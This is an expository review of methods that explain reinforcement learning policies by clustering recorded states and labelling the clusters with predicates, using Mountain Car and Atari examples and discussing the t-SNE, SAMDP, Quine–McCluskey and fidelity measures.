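# Explaining reinforcement learning policies by clustering recorded states and labelling the clusters with predicates

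## Policies, trajectories and what a summary has to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. It receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward in the long run. When a neural network chooses the actions, the agent may perform very well, but nobody can work out its behaviour by reading the network's parameters. One family of methods addresses this by recording the agent as it acts, sorting the recorded situations into a few groups, and describing each group in plain phrases that a person has supplied, such as "the car is moving left". The result is a small diagram or a few sentences, often meant for readers who know nothing about machine learning. Judging how accurately such a summary describes the agent is harder than it looks, and we need to define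 some terms to state the question precisely.

### States, policies and values

Researchers usually model the setting as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, typically as a list of numbers called features. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action, and the *reward function* gives the number that the agent receives for the step. ("Markov" means that these depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.)

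A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, written $\pi(s)=a$. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state, written $\pi(a|s)$, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an agent's run. Many tasks run in episodes, which end at a goal, a failure or a time limit, after which the task restarts.

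The *value function* measures how good it is to be in a state:

$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}\;\Big|\; s_t=s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula adds up the rewards an agent receives when it starts in $s$ and follows its policy, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy.

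The formula defines the true value. A trained agent usually has only an estimate of it, and most of the methods discussed here record that estimate. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) instead treats the agent as a black box, with no access to its internals, and computes a value for each recorded state by adding up the discounted rewards that actually followed. This value can differ from the agent's estimate, because the estimate may be wrong.

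*Policy entropy* measures how evenly a stochastic policy spreads its probability in a given state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

With three actions and natural logarithms, equal probabilities give an entropy of about 1.10, while probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent give about 0.11. Low entropy means that the agent strongly prefers one action. An agent can have that preference even in a state where any other action would do as well, so low entropy doesn't show that the choice matters much.

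Two training algorithms come up repeatedly. DQN (Deep Q-Network) trains a neural network to estimate $Q$, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, so its policy is deterministic. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action, so its policy is stochastic. Entropy is useful only for PPO agents, because a deterministic policy has zero entropy everywhere. A similar measure for a DQN agent has to be built from the $Q$ estimates.

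### Mountain Car

A small driving task makes all of this concrete. A car sits at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. The documentation page for Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, part of a software library of test environments, gives the exact rules. The state has two features: position $x$, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity $v$, from −0.07 to 0.07. There are three actions: accelerate left, don't accelerate, accelerate right. Writing these as $u=-1,0,1$, each step updates the state by

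$$v' = v + 0.001\,u - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. The episode ends when the car reaches the flag at 0.5 or after 200 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, so without discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up to the flag. It can change the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity pulls back by as much as 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope. A car that starts at −0.5 and accelerates right the whole time stalls near −0.27, less than a quarter of the way to the flag. It has to drive left first, away from the flag, and use the left-hand slope to build up speed. This makes the task a good test for explanations, because someone who sees only the valley and the flag will probably guess the agent's behaviour wrong.

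### One decision or the whole policy

A *local* explanation covers a single decision, such as why the car has just accelerated left. For an agent that plays a video game, it might be a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that most influenced the chosen action. A *global* explanation describes the policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reports this distinction from earlier surveys and adds an intermediate target, the explanation of a particular sequence of steps.

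Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one. Learning that velocity mattered at step 41 and position at step 42 doesn't tell the onlooker about the need to back up the left slope. A global explanation, by contrast, must leave out almost everything. In *CAPS*, a method that clusters recorded states and labels the clusters with phrases supplied by a person, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) point out that a diagram of a 100-step episode could need 100 nodes if each state had its own. A summary has to put some states in the same node, so the method needs a way to choose which states to group.

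### Three grounds for grouping states

*State abstraction* means treating groups of states as single units. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, define it as a function that maps each original state to an abstract state. An abstraction is useful only if it has fewer abstract states than original ones. The definition doesn't specify which states belong together, but states are commonly grouped because they have similar features, lead the agent to take the same action, or have similar value.

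These grounds for grouping states can produce different clusters, even in a task as small as Mountain Car. A car at position 0.45, just short of the flag, might be at rest or moving right at 0.05. Accelerating right is the best action in both states, so grouping by action puts them together, but grouping by value separates them. One more step takes the moving car just past 0.5 and ends the episode, so its undiscounted value is −1. The car at rest gains less than 0.0005 of velocity on its first step and takes 14 steps to reach the flag, so its value is −14.

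Whether the features of these two states are similar depends on the scale. The positions are identical and the velocities differ by 0.05, which is small compared with the position range of 1.8 but more than a third of the velocity range. An algorithm that measures distance on the raw numbers will treat the states as neighbours, but one that first rescales each feature to its own range may not. Similar features also don't guarantee a similar action. Moving the car at rest down to 0.37 hardly changes its features, but gravity now outweighs the engine. The car slides back even at full throttle, so a sensible policy sends it left for another run-up.

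Walsh and colleagues summarise earlier proofs about planning with groups of states, which means computing a good policy from the groups instead of the original states. If the states in each group share both their best action and the value of that action, the policy that is optimal for the groups is also optimal in the original task. If they share only their best action, it may not be. In Walsh and colleagues' example, a grid world whose states have four variables, grouping by best action alone kept one variable and grouping by action and value kept two. A standard planner using the one-variable abstraction then produced a suboptimal policy. The theorem is no objection to grouping by action when summarising a finished policy, because the summary isn't used for planning. But grouping by action does discard information about how well things are going for the agent, and hence where it is likely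 to end up.

Bewley and Lawry measured the trade-off directly. Their method grows a decision tree that divides the recorded states by thresholds on their features. It weights three aims: the states in a leaf should share an action, share a value, and change in a similar way from one step to the next. They ran it on 10,000 recorded steps from each of four agents that drove along a straight road under different rewards. For each quantity, a tree grown for that quantity alone always had the lowest error. Large trees grown with equal weights did nearly as well on action and state change, but noticeably less well on value. The compromise is encouraging, but on action and state change the equal-weight trees lagged most at around 50 to 100 leaves and caught up only beyond that, and a diagram with 100 nodes is already more than most people will read.

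### Predicates and policy graphs

A group of states is a set of numbers, so these methods use *predicates* to describe it in words. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a state, paired with a readable phrase. For example, the test $v<0$ could be paired with "the car is moving left". For Mountain Car, McCalmon and colleagues used five predicates about position, such as "high up on the left slope", and five about velocity, such as "moving right quickly". Someone has to write the predicates and decide where "slowly" stops and "quickly" starts. This is easy when the features are position and velocity, but much harder when a state is a screen of pixels.

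A *policy graph* links the groups in a directed graph. Its nodes are abstract states, and its edges carry actions and transition probabilities. Each probability is usually estimated as the share of recorded steps starting in one abstract state that end in another. Mountain Car has no randomness after the start, but its policy graph still needs probabilities because a PPO agent picks its actions partly by chance, and because an abstract state covers many positions and velocities, some of which are one step from the next group and others ten.

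In McCalmon and colleagues' graph of their trained Mountain Car agent, the car starts at the bottom and alternates between its actions until it has the momentum to get high up the left slope. There it stops accelerating with high probability, and its momentum takes it up the right slope to the flag. They call this strategy optimal, but it can't be quite optimal, since a car that also accelerated right on the way down would reach the flag sooner and lose less reward. The graph should still show this strategy, because a summary has to describe the agent's actual policy, including its suboptimal actions.

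Methods of this kind don't form a recognised branch. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. The methods relevant here all explain a whole policy, but they fall into separate groups. CAPS and the Abstract Policy Graphs of Topin and Veloso are among nine works that build a graph as a readable substitute for the policy. TripleTree is among eight that cluster states, as is Hayes and Shah's work on describing sets of states with predicates. Zahavy and colleagues' clustering of a network's internal activations is one of three works on visual analysis. Each group is smaller than the 17 works that imitate a policy with a decision tree or the 32 that explain single actions with saliency maps. The split across groups may be one reason why comparisons are scarce. Across the whole field, Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers compared their explanations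 with those of another method.

### Faithful groups and faithful words

There are two ways for a cluster-and-predicate summary to be wrong, and they call for different tests.

One test of the groups is whether a reader can predict the agent's action from the group a state belongs to. The reader can do this if the agent accelerates right in 95 per cent of the group's states, but if the three actions split 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the group is nearly useless for prediction, however natural it looks. The usual measure is the fidelity score, the share of time steps at which the action predicted from the summary matches the one the agent takes.

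The other concerns how readers interpret the labels. A reader who sees the label "high up on the left slope" will picture certain states, which may not be the states in the group.

A group of states can have an accurate label and still not predict the agent's next action. Suppose a group contains slow-moving states near the valley floor, and the agent accelerates left in half of them and right in the other half. The label "at the bottom" is true of every state, but a reader can't use it to predict the action. A group can also predict the action perfectly but lack a useful label. Suppose the car is moving left in every state of a group and the agent always accelerates left, but the predicates describe only position. The best available label is then something like "on the left slope or at the bottom or on the right slope", which covers the whole valley.

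CAPS forms the clusters first and attaches the phrases afterwards, so, as McCalmon and colleagues note, the choice of predicates does not affect the fidelity of the graph. They present this as an advantage, and it does prevent a careless set of predicates from making the groups worse. It also means that a high fidelity score is no evidence that the labels are accurate, since shuffling all of them would leave the score unchanged. Methods that use the predicates to define the groups avoid this problem, because each label is then true of its group by definition, but the agent may not behave consistently within a group that is easy to name.

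## Clustering a network's internal activations, from 2016

States can be grouped by a neural network's activations as well as by features, actions and values. Activations are the layers of intermediate numbers that the network computes from a state before it produces an output. If two states produce nearly the same activations in the last of these layers, the network will compute nearly the same output for both, however different they look to a person. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) used these activations to study DQN agents that played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman.

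A state in these games is a stack of screen images, and the distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their differences matter in the game. In Seaquest, for example, only a few pixels show whether the submarine has a rescued diver on board, but it refills its air if it surfaces with a diver and loses a life if it surfaces without one.

In the conference paper, a person did the grouping. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) automated it the same year, and a longer version of *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) includes both analyses.

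### From activations to a map

Zahavy and colleagues let a trained DQN play and recorded 120,000 game states in the order of play. For each state they kept the screen image, the network's value estimates and the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. They compressed the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and then to two with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding).

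t-SNE places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. It first turns distances into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

This number is large only if $x_j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $x_i$. A setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count, and the algorithm chooses each $\sigma_i$ to match. Combining $p_{j|i}$ with $p_{i|j}$ gives one number $p_{ij}$ for the pair. On the plane, the corresponding number $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, and the algorithm moves the points $y$ step by step to reduce

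$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing close neighbours far apart adds much more to this sum than placing distant points close together. A t-SNE map therefore shows which points are neighbours more reliably than it shows how far apart the groups are.

The map consists of unlabelled dots. To interpret it, Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs that extracted features from the screen, such as the ball's position or the number of missing bricks in Breakout, and coloured the dots by each feature in turn. They could also click on a dot to see its image, then step backwards and forwards through the game from there.

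### Grouping the map automatically

The automatic version uses k-means, which starts with $K$ cluster centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Ordinary k-means ignores the order of the points, so an agent may seem to hop back and forth between clusters at every step. Ben Zrihem and colleagues changed the assignment rule so that the state at time $t$ goes to the centre $\mu_i$ that minimises

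$$\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\|x_j-\mu_i\|^2$$

The sum is smallest for the centre nearest to the average of the $2w+1$ states around time $t$, so the rule in effect smooths the trajectory before assigning states to clusters. Each point had three coordinates, the two from the map and the network's value estimate. The workshop paper used 20 clusters and $w=2$. For the longer version, the researchers searched over 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7.

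The resulting graph is a *Semi-Aggregated Markov Decision Process* (SAMDP). It is "aggregated" because each node replaces many states, and "semi" because, as in a semi-Markov decision process, one action can last for several time steps. Each of these long actions, called a skill, is whatever the agent does between entering cluster $i$ and entering cluster $j$. The recordings give the average length $k_{ij}$ of each skill, the discounted reward $R_{ij}$ the agent collects during it, and the probability $P_{ij}$ of going from $i$ to $j$.

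This model is a policy graph whose edges have lengths and probabilities, but it doesn't specify which joystick moves make up a skill. A reader therefore can't use it to predict the agent's next action, which rules out a fidelity score.

### The value mean square error

Zahavy and colleagues judged the graph by its values instead. If the graph is a good model of the agent's play, the value of each cluster should satisfy

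$$v(c_i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij}+\gamma^{k_{ij}}v(c_j)\right)$$

In matrix form the solution is $v_{SAMDP}=(I-\gamma^kP)^{-1}r$. (Both papers print a plus sign in place of the minus, presumably by mistake.) They compared this with $v_{DQN}$, the network's own value estimates averaged over the states in each cluster:

$$\text{VMSE}=\frac{\|v_{DQN}-v_{SAMDP}\|}{\|v_{DQN}\|}$$

Suppose a graph has two clusters. The network's average estimates for them are 10 and 5, and the graph's are 9 and 6. The difference between the two sets of estimates has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the network's estimates have length $\sqrt{125}$, so the VMSE is $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{125}$, or about 0.13.

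Zahavy and colleagues plot the two sets of values and call them very similar, but give no figure for the error. This similarity is limited evidence that the graph is accurate. They had already used the VMSE as one of four criteria for choosing the graph, so a good score is partly a result of selection. They also tested 10,000 graphs with randomly formed clusters and found none that scored better, but random clusters are easy to beat because they scatter consecutive moments of play across the whole graph. The VMSE also mixes errors in the graph with errors in the network's own estimates, so a perfectly accurate graph of an agent with bad estimates would still score badly.

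Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether the graph could give warning of a bad game. They built a graph from 100 games and estimated its transitions separately for the best and the worst of them. They then followed 60 new games and "ejected" the agent once its moves between clusters looked more like those of the worst games. The average reward in games without an ejection was higher than the average across all 60, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman. Nobody took over the ejected games, so the agent's play didn't improve, but the result suggests that the clusters carry information about how a game is going.

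### What the maps revealed, and who named the groups

In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side and trap the ball above the wall. Three clusters on the map held states in which the agent was digging on the left. The agent stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was open, then moved to clusters that differed in the ball's position relative to the bricks. Another cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network's value estimates there were as high as in the other tunnel clusters. This cluster is probably the best argument for grouping states by activations, since nobody would have thought to write a feature for that bug.

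The Seaquest map helped explain why the agent scored only about 5,000 points, against roughly 100,000 for human experts. States with a rescued diver had their own clusters, but their value estimates were no higher. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large reward requires six. In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order. States with a valuable bonus box on screen had low value estimates, which Zahavy and colleagues attributed to DQN's training, because it clips every reward to between −1 and 1.

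People supplied all the words in these findings. A cluster could be labelled "digging the tunnel" because someone had written a tunnel detector and then looked at the screens. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the first version, objected that the method "remains largely a manual process" and that related states could be spread over several clusters with unclear boundaries. Ben Zrihem and colleagues themselves called reading the map tedious and said it took an experienced eye.

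Their automatic graphs, which McCalmon and colleagues later used as a baseline in a user test, label each node with the average of its screen images. In Breakout, this worked for a cluster with one main exit, whose average image shows the ball carving the left tunnel, but clusters with several exits had confusing average images. The images are therefore least helpful where the agent's behaviour is most varied and readers most need help.

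Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *CODEX*, generated the descriptions automatically by a different method. Their program reads the positions of objects off the screen and fills in sentence templates such as "The door is open". A language model turns the sentences into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups them so that one or two sentences can represent each group. For one episode in a small grid world, this cut 145 sentences to 11. But Mathes and colleagues clustered the agent's internal states separately from these sentences about the screen and compared the two sets of clusters by eye, so the summary could read well even if the agent's internal groups were quite different.

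### What a two-dimensional map can create or hide

Zahavy and colleagues ran k-means on the t-SNE coordinates, so any distortion in the map also distorts the graph. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud with no groups in it. The t-SNE map showed clear clusters at perplexity 2 but spread the same points evenly at perplexity 30. They also show that cluster sizes on a t-SNE map mean nothing, and that the distances between clusters may mean nothing.

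Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, found a problem that no choice of perplexity can fix. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the map stays the same. For example, if distances are 1 within each of two groups and 10 between them, adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE still draws them as clearly as before.

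Groups can also disappear from the map. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of a high-dimensional dataset with two real clusters, both clusters disappeared from the map. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and in experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. This is a problem for finding an agent's rare and strange states. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) prove that when more than three original points are all equally far apart, the best possible two-dimensional map by t-SNE's own measure puts them all on one spot. In practice the algorithm usually stops at a more informative arrangement.

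These results don't refute the Atari findings. Bergam and colleagues' construction can need almost as many dimensions as there are points, whereas Zahavy and colleagues had 120,000 points in 50 dimensions. The construction also preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps its nearest neighbours. The tunnel-digging clusters have separate support, because the agent stays in them until the tunnel is open, which anyone can check on the screen. A boundary on the map with no matching change in the game is much less trustworthy.

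### Trajectory clustering on Mountain Car

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) again used Mountain Car, in a version where the car can accelerate by any amount in either direction. The reward was −1 per step and 100 at the flag. Remman and Lekkas started a trained policy from 100 states spread evenly over position and velocity, and recorded the 64 activations of the second-to-last layer. They reduced these to 13 dimensions with PaCMAP, a method designed to preserve both local and large-scale structure. The TRACLUS algorithm then cut each trajectory where it changed direction sharply and grouped pieces that ran close together.

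Clustering all 64 activations directly gave 17 clusters, some of which mixed different behaviour. In one, the car accelerated right in some places and left in others. So similar activations don't guarantee similar actions, perhaps because a small difference can change the action when the choice is close. Reducing the activations first gave 42 clusters, which separated the behaviour more finely but are a lot to read for a task with two features.

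Remman and Lekkas examined the region where the car has barely enough energy to reach the flag without another run-up. Two trajectories began in a cluster that they interpreted as "accelerate right to get up the hill". One car reached the flag directly. The other, which started at −0.35 with velocity 0.028, accelerated right and then turned back to the left hill. They concluded that the policy had learned the task incorrectly there. To test this, they forced full acceleration to the left on the first step only and let the policy control the remaining steps. The total reward rose from 17 to 22, meaning the car arrived five steps sooner. In a second test, with the car at rest at −0.7, forcing full acceleration to the right for three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41.

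Changing the policy's actions is a much better test than inspecting a map, because the reward could have fallen. The test shows that the policy's first moves were suboptimal from those two starting points. "Misunderstood" is a stronger claim, and the policy may just have had little practice in such states. Remman and Lekkas concede that someone who knew the task could have found the faults without clustering.

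### Building the clusters into training

Other researchers changed the network so that it would form clusters as it learned. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) gave a DQN a set of trainable cluster centres for each action, with each centre tied to a fixed value, and added a second network that turned the centres back into images. The clusters looked well separated on a t-SNE map, but the images predicted the policy poorly. When Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing each screen with the images, their choices matched the agent's actions at most 31 per cent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man.

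Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, replaced t-SNE altogether. They trained PPO agents on games whose levels change from one episode to the next, so that states can't end up together merely because the scenery is fixed. A small extra network learns to map the activations to two dimensions while preserving their relative distances, and a second component assigns each point to the nearest of eight centres. The cluster number then goes back into the policy as an input. Training minimises

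$$L_{total}=L_{DRL}+f\,(w_1L_{map}+w_2L_{cluster})$$

where $L_{DRL}$ is the usual PPO loss, $L_{map}$ penalises distorted distances, $L_{cluster}$ pulls the centres towards nearby points, and $f$ grows with the agent's score so that clustering matters little until the agent plays well. The agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents.

Halving the number of states or changing the random seed rearranged a t-SNE map but left the learned map unchanged. That is almost guaranteed, since the learned map is a fixed function once training ends, and it doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same eight clusters. More interestingly, in Ninja, a jumping game, training brought together states that look less alike. The average pixel distance between a state and its cluster's mean image was 88 for an untrained network and 142 for a trained one.

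Zhang and colleagues still named the clusters by hand, describing each in a sentence or two. Fifteen paid raters watched clips sorted by cluster and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the clips showed a consistent skill, matched the description and helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5. The raters saw no randomly sorted clips for comparison and were not asked to predict what the agent would do next.

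Two of Zhang and colleagues' examples show that a plausible cluster name can mislead. They described one Ninja cluster as the agent moving to the right edge and touching a mushroom, but in one episode the agent stayed in that cluster while it moved back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom visible. A wall on the right seems to have been enough to place it there. In Jumper, where a radar points towards a hidden carrot, they named a cluster "touching the carrot below". When they erased the carrot from one of its frames, the frame stayed in the cluster, so that cluster apparently depended on the radar.

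## Describing sets of states with predicates, 2017

In the work on video games, an algorithm formed the clusters and a person then had to name them. Hayes and Shah (2017) automated the naming in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Their intended users were people who work alongside robots, who often can't read a robot's control code and might learn little from it if they could.

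In the 2017 method, a person asks a question, such as "when do you move right?", and that question, rather than clustering, determines which recorded states belong together. An algorithm then looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of those states and false of the others.

### From annotated code to a graph

The programmer first writes the predicates, then annotates the robot's control program with short tags that mark what the system should record. As the robot runs, the system logs each action together with the state in which the robot took it. The system then turns this log into a directed graph, with states as nodes and actions as edges. If the robot has passed through a state many times, the log also shows how often it took each action there.

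The system uses this graph as a store of examples for answering questions, and people are not meant to read it. Because the system needs only the log, the same procedure works for neural networks and hand-written programs. However, the answers cover only situations that came up during logging.

### Three questions

To answer "When do you do X?", the method divides the recorded states into targets, where the agent does X, and non-targets, where it does not. A good answer is true of the targets and false of the non-targets. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) extends the method to teams of agents and restates the procedure in detail. In that version, a state is a target if the agent ever did X there. This makes no difference for a deterministic policy, but if a PPO agent accelerated left on only one of a hundred visits to a state,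 that state would still be a target for "When do you accelerate left?"

Answering "Why didn't you do X?" requires comparing the present state with the states in which the agent does X. In Boggess and colleagues' version, the present state is the only target and those other states are the non-targets. The answer is then whatever distinguishes the present state from the non-targets, for example that the camera sees no part.

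The question "What will you do when Y?" reverses the process. The questioner supplies the predicates, and the system finds the recorded states that satisfy them and answers from the actions taken there. The baseline that Boggess and colleagues use lists every action the agent may take in those states. This takes little computation because the system doesn't have to describe a set of states, but the questioner may not learn much from the list.

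### Turning a set of states into a sentence

The "when" and "why not" questions both need a description of the target states. With $n$ predicates, each state $s$ becomes a vector of $n$ truth values:

$$b(s)=(p_1(s),p_2(s),\dots,p_n(s))$$

Each vector can be read as a series of conditions joined by "and", and the target set as a list of these series joined by "or". This list is correct but usually far too long to say aloud. Hayes and Shah shorten it with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s for finding the shortest equivalent of a logical formula.

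They illustrate it with two predicates, C1 and C2, and target states that have the vectors (C1 true, C2 false) and (C1 false, C2 false). The full description is "C1 and not C2, or not C1 and not C2". The two halves differ only in C1, so C1 doesn't matter and the description reduces to "not C2".

The algorithm repeats this merging until no more merges are possible, then selects the merged statements it needs. An invented example from Mountain Car uses three predicates, "on the right side", "moving left" and "moving fast", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The agent accelerates left whenever the car is moving left, and also when it is on the right side and moving slowly to the right. The target vectors are therefore 010, 011, 110, 111 and 100.

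In the merging stage, 010 and 011 differ only in the last place, so they merge into 01–, where the dash means that the value doesn't matter. Likewise, 110 and 111 merge into 11–. 01– and 11– differ only in the first place, so they merge into –1–, or "moving left". The vector 100 can merge with 110 to give 1–0, or "on the right side and not moving fast". Neither –1– nor 1–0 can merge further.

In the selection stage, the algorithm looks for the smallest set of merged statements that covers every target vector. Only 1–0 covers 100 and only –1– covers 111, so the set must include both. A template then produces a sentence such as "I accelerate left when I am moving left, or when I am on the right side and not moving fast." Its three short phrases describe exactly the same target set as the original five vectors of three truth values each.

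The description becomes less informative as the target states cover more combinations of predicate values. In the earlier example with C1 and C2, the description was "not C2". Adding a target state with the vector (false, true) makes three of the four combinations targets, and the shortest description becomes "not C1 or not C2". This is still exact, but it rules out only the case in which both are true. If a state with (true, true) is also a target, the description has no conditions left, because it must cover every combination. The agent may still be choosing its action by a strict rule, but one that can't be expressed in terms of C1 and C2.

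The algorithm also needs a rule for combinations that never occurred in the log. Suppose the only target vector is (true, false), the only non-target vector is (false, true), and the other two never occurred. If the algorithm treats unseen combinations as non-targets, it must return "C1 and not C2". If it can treat them as either targets or non-targets, which is standard practice in circuit design, it can return either "C1" or "not C2". These descriptions are shorter, but each also makes predictions about combinations the agent has never faced, and the two descriptions' predictions disagree. Someone who hears "I do this when C1 is true" can't tell which of the combinations it covers were observed.

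### When the vocabulary can't separate two states

An exact description requires that no target state has the same vector as a non-target state. Writing $T$ for the targets and $N$ for the non-targets, the condition is

$$\{b(s):s\in T\}\cap\{b(s):s\in N\}=\varnothing$$

Predicates can easily fail to distinguish states that call for different actions. In the earlier Mountain Car example, with two cars at rest near the flag, a sensible policy sends the car at 0.45 right and the car at 0.37 left. If the predicates are "on the right slope" and "moving", both cars have the vector (true, false), so no formula built from these predicates can be true of one car and false of the other.

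The description then has to be wrong about some of the states. Suppose the log contains 30 states with this vector, and the agent accelerates right in 20 of them and left in 10. If the answer to "when do you accelerate right?" includes the vector, it is wrong about the 10 states in which the agent accelerates left. If the answer leaves the vector out, it misses the 20 states in which the agent accelerates right. Hayes and Shah call these errors overstatement and understatement, which correspond to false positives and false negatives. McCalmon and colleagues later gave such contradictory regions as a reason for labelling states differently in CAPS.

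Better minimisation can't help, because the information is already lost once the states are converted to vectors. The only fix is to add another predicate, such as "close enough to the flag to get there from rest". But to think of that predicate, someone must already know where the agent's choice of action changes, which is often what the questioner wanted to find out.

The log records what the agent did in each state, so a program can count the states that a description wrongly includes and those it misses. No similar check was possible for a cluster that somebody had named by looking at the screen. These counts don't measure how informative a description is. For example, "not C1 or not C2" can have no errors and still give the listener almost no information.

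### Parts, poles and inspections

Hayes and Shah tried the method on three controllers that work in very different ways.

| Task | Controller | Predicates | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering parts on a 4×4 grid | Tabular reinforcement learning, which stores its estimates in a table | 9 | 512 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | Neural network | 10 | 1,024 |
| Inspecting parts | Hand-written code | 6 | 64 |

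The parts delivery log contained 250 observed actions, so it would cover fewer than half of the 512 combinations even if every action had happened in a different state. Many of the rest are presumably impossible, since a robot can't be in two places at once, but much can still depend on how unobserved combinations are treated.

They also compared the generated descriptions with an expert's. Agreement is stronger evidence for some controllers than for others. Hand-written code contains its conditions explicitly, so an expert can read off the right answer, and a match is good evidence that the method works. A 4×4 grid is also small enough for an expert to work out the answer by hand.

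The generated and expert descriptions differ for the pole, which is the hard case. Nobody wrote the network's rules, so an expert's description probably draws on how a competent controller ought to balance a pole, by pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling. The network may do something else in states that a good controller rarely enters, or may also respond to the cart's position. Where the generated description differs from the expert's, it could therefore be more accurate, or the difference could be an artefact of the ten predicates or of a short log. Counting each description's false positives and false negatives on fresh runs could decide between these explanations, which comparing the sentences can't do.

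Part inspection is the most natural setting for the "why didn't you" question, and Hayes and Shah say their system helps non-experts diagnose faults. If a robot lets a part go by and answers "my camera didn't see a part", a technician knows where to look. But the differences the method finds need not be causes. Suppose a part was in view and the workshop lights were on in every recorded inspection, and now no part is in view and the lights are off. "The lights are off" and "there is no part in view" separate the present state from the inspections equally well and are equally short, so the algorithm could return either, even if the code never checks the lights.

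Hayes and Shah did not test the descriptions on users, so the claim about fault diagnosis rests on the example answers. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) studied how quickly, accurately and confidently people understand logical explanations of an agent's actions in highway driving, emergency triage and the finger-counting game chopsticks. The size of the formula, the subject matter and the use of negation all affected comprehension significantly. The effect of size supports the effort to shorten the formula. Other formal properties that researchers usually associate with readability predicted comprehension poorly.

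The result about negation matters here because Quine–McCluskey treats "not C2" as no harder than "C2". A programmer can avoid some negations by supplying a phrase for the false case, such as "moving slowly" for "not moving fast". This doesn't always work, because the opposite of "moving left" is "moving right or standing still", which is longer than "not moving left".

### A test on recorded runs

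The three cases give little idea of how often the descriptions are right. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this for the 2017 method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, which proposes a replacement for it. They call the 2017 method APE (Autonomous Policy Explanation). They recorded about 10,000 steps from each of several trained agents and gave every feature one predicate, "high" or "low". The dividing line between the two was either the feature's median or a threshold chosen by a small decision tree to separate the agent's actions.

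The descriptions were turned into a set of rules so that they could be scored. Each condition in a description adds weight to its action, based on how often the condition and the action occurred together. The rules select the action with the most weight, which gives each description a fidelity score.

APE produced no description for Mountain Car. The task's two features allow only four combinations of high and low, as in the C1 and C2 example. All four occurred in the recorded data, so the formula had no conditions left. The same happened on CartPole, the standard version of the pole-balancing task. CartPole's four features allow 16 combinations, compared with 1,024 for Hayes and Shah's ten predicates.

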